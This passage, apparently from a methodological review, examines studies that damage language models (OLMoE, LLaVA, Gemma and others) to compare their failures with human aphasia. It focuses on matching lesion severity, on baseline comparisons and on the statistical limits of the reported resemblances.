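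The shapes of the curves are weak evidence of modularity for another reason. The Aphasia Quotient measures the severity of impairment, so separate curves show that one lesion did more harm than the other, which can happen without any difference in function. The convergence in the dense model could be a floor effect, since two falling curves must meet if both approach the lowest scores the damaged model can produce.

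Wang and colleagues also silenced one unit at a time and measured the effect on different kinds of grammatical judgement. In OLMoE, the experts linked to aphasia mattered for particular groups of judgements, while in the dense model the importance of the selected dimensions was diffuse. But an expert contains about a thousand such dimensions. Silencing just one may change accuracy so little that chance largely determines its ranking, and the pattern would then look diffuse even if the model had specialised groups of dimensions.

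An earlier experiment on OLMoE suggests that the two kinds of impairment need different amounts of damage. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ranked experts by how much losing them harmed judgements of grammar or of similarity in meaning, then damaged from 10% to 100% of the experts on each list. They report that Broca-like deficits were associated with widespread damage and Wernicke-like deficits with more localised damage, which fits the faster fall of the Wernicke curve in the later study. Damaging 2% of the experts may therefore be moderate damage for one kind of impairment and severe damage for the other.

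### Matching models by loss of performance

The usual remedy for unequal doses is to compare models after they have lost the same share of their performance. For each model, one lesions the same kind of component at many severities and calculates the share of ability lost, with the same correction for chance as in the pruning comparisons. One then compares the failure profiles at severities where this share is equal. Here are invented results for a small and a large model:

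| Ability lost | Small: severity | Small: loops | Small: invented words | Large: severity | Large: loops | Large: invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.15 | 12% | 3% | 0.40 | 11% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 28% | 8% | 0.60 | 14% | 22% |

When both models have lost 25% of their measured ability, they fail in similar ways, though the larger one needs a more severe lesion to reach that loss. At a 50% loss, the small model mostly repeats itself and the large one invents words, so the large model's greater tolerance for damage cannot explain the whole difference. The test of ability should be separate from the text used to count failures, and both models should initially score well above its minimum and well below its maximum.

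Perplexity avoids the ceiling of an accuracy score, but researchers must choose whether to match models by proportional increase or by final level. A tenfold increase takes one model from 5 to 50 and another from 60 to 600. The first may still write usable text when the second no longer can, so it helps to report both kinds of match.

Matching also fails if performance collapses between one severity and the next. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* set its threshold at a tenfold rise in perplexity, but the lesions that met it had very different effects on a larger set of Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose about 21-fold in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 89,000-fold in the smallest Llama model and 710,000-fold in the 70-billion-parameter one. In another 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 74% with one critical neuron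 removed, 46% with two and 0.0005% with three. To compare such a model with others at a moderate loss of performance, a researcher would have to weaken the third neuron gradually instead of removing it.

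## Whether lesioned language models resemble people with aphasia

Researchers disagree about how closely the failures of damaged language models resemble aphasia, and much of the disagreement comes from how they handle severity. Wang and colleagues reported Broca-like and Wernicke-like output after damaging up to 2% of a model's units. Yang and colleagues matched the naming errors of individual patients by searching thousands of lesions for the best fit to each patient. Roll and colleagues averaged over lesions ranging from mild to complete and found that people and models mostly have different symptoms. These results are compatible, because a lesion that reproduces a given patient's symptoms may exist even if most lesions produce symptoms unlike any patient's.

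### A best match for each patient

The naming study's 278 patients, who had language impairment after a stroke, took the same picture-naming test as LLaVA, so each person's answers give counts in the same seven categories, adding up to 175. A category matches if the model's count is within two standard deviations of the patient's. Yang and colleagues based the standard deviation on how much the scores of 156 people varied when they took the test twice.

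For 97.8% of patients, at least one lesion matched six or more of the seven counts. For 79.5%, at least one matched all seven. Each patient received the best match from 4,000 settings with 50 random seeds each, or 200,000 lesions. The share of patients matched on six or more categories depends heavily on how many lesions the search includes:

| Lesions tried for each patient | Patients matched |
|---|---|
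| One at random | 13.4% |
| Best of five at random | 34.9% |
| Best of 4,000 settings, one seed | 90.9% |
| Best of 4,000 settings, 50 seeds | 97.8% |

Many of the best matches also depend on a favorable random seed. With each patient's chosen setting fixed, the median result over the 50 seeds matched six or more categories for only 55.8% of patients, and all seven for 37.4%. This is still far better than a random lesion, but choosing the right severity could explain much of the improvement, because a patient who names 150 pictures correctly can match only a mild lesion, whichever layer is damaged.

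### What the baseline tests

A large enough search can find a match among artificial profiles too. If a fraction $q$ of profiles match a patient, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent profiles does is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.1\%$, this is 0.5% for five profiles and 98% for 4,000.

Yang and colleagues therefore compared real lesions with generated profiles, drawing five of each per patient. The real lesions matched six or more categories for 34.9% of patients, and the generated profiles did so for 25.8%. At five or more categories, the real lesions had no advantage (62.7% against 63.4%). This comparison used five draws instead of 200,000, and a full search of generated profiles might also match nearly every patient.

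The meaning of the nine-point advantage is also unclear, because the study describes the generated profiles in two ways. According to the main text, each category was drawn separately, which removes any relation between categories. According to the supplement, the profiles came from a multivariate normal distribution that preserves those relations. If the categories were drawn separately, the advantage suggests that the model's errors occur together in roughly the same combinations as patients' errors. If the profiles came from the multivariate normal distribution, the advantage could arise because that distribution fits the counts badly, since counts cannot fall below zero. Both versions take their average error rates from the lesioned model, so neither tests whether a simpler account, such as a mixture of normal and random naming, would fit the patients equally well.

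The matching rule is lenient in some categories. The tolerance is 23.2 answers for invented words, but the average patient produces only 14. If the tolerance applies in both directions, a model that never invents a word still matches the average patient in that category.

A lesioned model can match a patient on six of seven categories and still miss the patient's main error. For about 68 of the patients, the main error is a real word that sounds like the target, and these patients make 67 such errors on average. With half the units damaged in the most susceptible layer, such errors made up only 8.4% of the model's answers on average, or about 15 in 175. Yet all but four of these patients had a match on at least six categories, so for many of them the category that failed to match was probably the main error.

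The kind of damage also matters. Lesions made with noise matched all seven categories for 36.5% of the 81 patients, compared with 26.5% and 6.7% for the two zeroing methods, though the search also had more distinct lesions to choose from with noise.

### The same symptoms in people and models

Roll and colleagues compared their models with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of recorded speech. A thousand came from people with each of five types of aphasia, and another thousand from people without aphasia. Gemini scored the texts for the same symptoms as the models' responses. The table gives the average rate of the symptoms in each category. The last two columns cover only the prompts that ask for a few sentences of connected text:

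| Symptoms | People | Lesioned models | Lesioned, connected text | Intact, connected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 17.6% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Syntactic | 18.5% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Phonological | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loops, stock phrases, off-topic answers | 15.1% | 32.3% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

Some individual symptoms differ even more. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the model responses, and repetition loops appeared in 10.9% and 43.4%, respectively. The difference in the last category is the least certain, because a few models produce most of the loops. When Roll and colleagues resampled the models and the collections of human texts, the 95% interval for that difference included zero, while the intervals for the other four categories did not.

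The last two columns weaken the comparison because they show nearly the same symptoms in lesioned and intact models. The averages pool severities from 25% to 100% and include late layers, where lesions have almost no effect. The comparison is therefore largely between people with aphasia and models with little impairment beyond the loops that intact models also produce. It shows that a typical lesion from this set doesn't produce aphasia-like text, but it doesn't show how people with aphasia would compare with equally impaired models.

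The same problem affects symptoms that occur together. Roll and colleagues measured this with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated symptoms and 1 for symptoms that always appear together. In 561 texts labelled by speech-language pathologists, 33 pairs of symptoms had a phi above 0.2 in people, compared with three pairs in models. But phi cannot be large when one symptom is rare and the other common. If their rates are $p$ and $q$, with $p \le q$, its highest possible value is

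$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

At the models' rates for word-finding trouble (0.3%) and loops (43.4%), the highest possible correlation is 0.06, so this pair could not pass 0.2. At the human rates, the maximum is 0.65. The models' rates come from a different sample than the 561 texts, but some pairs may be missing only because the models rarely showed most symptoms.

Roll and colleagues compared each type of aphasia with each damaged matrix to find the closest resemblances, and only one result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lesions to the key matrix resembled anomic aphasia, in which the main difficulty is finding words, with a cosine similarity of 0.81. These lesions also had a similarity of 0.70 to people without aphasia. Anomic aphasia is typically mild, so the resemblance may reflect mild impairment more than a particular type of aphasia.

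They also measured the probability Gemma assigned to 50 texts by people with aphasia and 50 by people without, a test that uses neither symptom scores nor averages over severity. If a lesion made the model's language more aphasic, the aphasic texts should become more probable relative to the others. Completely removing the key or the gate matrix in layer 10 made both groups more probable. The gap between them was 0.56 standard deviations in the intact model, 0.52 after the key lesion and 0.54 after the gate lesion. This is evidence against a resemblance, though it covers only two lesions in one model.

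### Comparing at equal impairment

A fairer comparison would match people and models on overall impairment before comparing their symptoms. Both can answer the yes-or-no and word-choice questions in the Text Aphasia Battery. For each group of patients, a researcher could select lesions that lower a model's score on these questions to the group's score, subtract the symptoms the intact model already has, and compare the rest. If people and models then had similar mixes of symptoms, severity would explain most of the difference between their pooled averages.

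Roll and colleagues partly made this comparison by looking only at responses with at least one symptom. Loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers still dominated in the models, while the human symptoms were spread across the semantic, syntactic and fluency categories. However, many of the selected responses would have failed without any lesion.

The naming study gives a better hint because its search in effect adjusted severity for each patient. The lesioned model still produced too few real words that sound like the target, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its vocabulary not being organised by sound. Phonological symptoms were also very rare in the text models. Matching models and patients on impairment would therefore probably narrow the gap in semantic symptoms but leave most of the gap in sound-based errors.

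The decoding method would also have to be held constant. The correlation between people and models in which symptoms occur together was 0.37 under greedy decoding and 0.04 under random sampling with a repetition penalty.

### Recovering a lesion from its errors

If a patient's errors match a lesion in layer 20, that does not show that something like layer 20 has failed in the patient, because very different lesions can match the same person. One patient's profile fitted both noise of 1.1 on 10% of the units in layer 10 and noise of 1.6 on 30% of the units in layer 34.

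Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, tested how much the errors reveal about the lesion. They damaged LLaVA at 4,840 settings and trained a second neural network to infer each lesion from the resulting answers. It used either 166 features, including the wording of the answers and the model's probabilities, or only the rates of the seven response categories:

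| What the network inferred | 166 features | Seven rates only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact layer | 14.8% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Layer to within five | 77.6% | 35.1% | 27.5% |
| Proportion of units, variance explained | 57.0% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Noise level, variance explained | 31.5% | 24.6% | 0% |

The seven rates carry nearly as much information about the proportion of damaged units as the full set of features does, but little about which layer was damaged. Some failures to identify the layer were unavoidable, because 440 of the settings had no damaged units.

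The researchers then applied each inferred lesion to a fresh copy of LLaVA, which reproduced the original profile in 81.4% of cases. In a repeat of the test, the rate was 79.9%. It fell to 62.8% when they replaced the inferred layer with a random one, and to 42.4% when they kept the layer but used the average intensity. Yang and colleagues conclude that intensity must be recovered case by case, while the layer can only be narrowed down to an "equivalence class", a group of layers in which damage has much the same effect. These groups cannot span the whole network, because a random layer would then have worked as well as the inferred one. Using a random layer lowered the rate most when the original lesion was in the first ten layers.

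The scoring rule makes this conclusion easier to reach, however. A reproduction counted as faithful if the two sets of seven rates had a cosine similarity above 0.85 and a correlation above 0.90. Suppose one lesion leaves 80% correct answers and 20% semantic errors, and another leaves 80% correct answers and 20% invented words. Their cosine similarity is 0.94 and their correlation 0.93, so the second would count as a faithful copy of the first even though they share no type of error. At mild severities, the rule mostly tests whether the rates of correct answers match. Some layers may therefore look equivalent only because differences in their errors barely affect the score.

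The researchers also applied the network to the 278 patients, whose records contain only the seven rates and a few figures derived from them. Among those with a diagnosis, the inferred proportion of damaged units rose from 39% in stroke survivors without aphasia to 55% in people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The order is plausible, but the values are not calibrated for patients, because people who score almost normally should need very little damage. The average inferred layer was about 12 for Broca's aphasia and 23 for anomic aphasia, but this is weak evidence about location. Damage to LLaVA's early layers does more harm, so the network may assign severely impaired patients to early layers because they make more errors.

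Lesion-symptom mapping relates the site of people's brain damage to their deficits. *Stroke lesions as a Rosetta Stone for language model interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an external reference for judging which parts of a model are necessary for language. Here too, a model and a patient may make similar errors because they are equally impaired, so a claim that the location of the damage explains the errors needs a comparison with equally severe damage elsewhere in the model.

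### Adding damage until the text looks aphasic

Researchers can also let the outcome determine the severity. The head-removal search in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* stopped once its classifier gave the intended type of aphasia a probability above 50%. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, which covered 11 models, two storytelling or description tasks and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's). In the other 12 cases, the models produced scrambled, machine-like text. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

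Being free to vary the severity made a large difference. An older method, which removes a fixed 1% of the weights in a matrix, reached the target in two of 42 cases. When the researchers combined such lesions until the classifier recognised the target, the number rose to 25. The same classifier guided the search and judged its success, which gives the second method an advantage.

The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only one of 184 answers to new prompts, although nearly all the lesions still damaged the text. The classifier could recognise the types on such prompts. It found the intended type in 67 of 153 new answers when the researchers steered intact models with a vector computed from patients' transcripts, compared with one of 139 from lesioned versions of the same models. The lesions therefore seem to combine general damage with a close fit to a single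 answer. Broca and Wernicke lesions in the same model also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion.

For most heads in a lesion, restoring that head alone made the text stop resembling the target. The classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambles and only 13% as healthy speech. This is another reason to doubt that these lesions reproduce a type of aphasia. If they did, slightly smaller lesions should usually produce a milder form of it.
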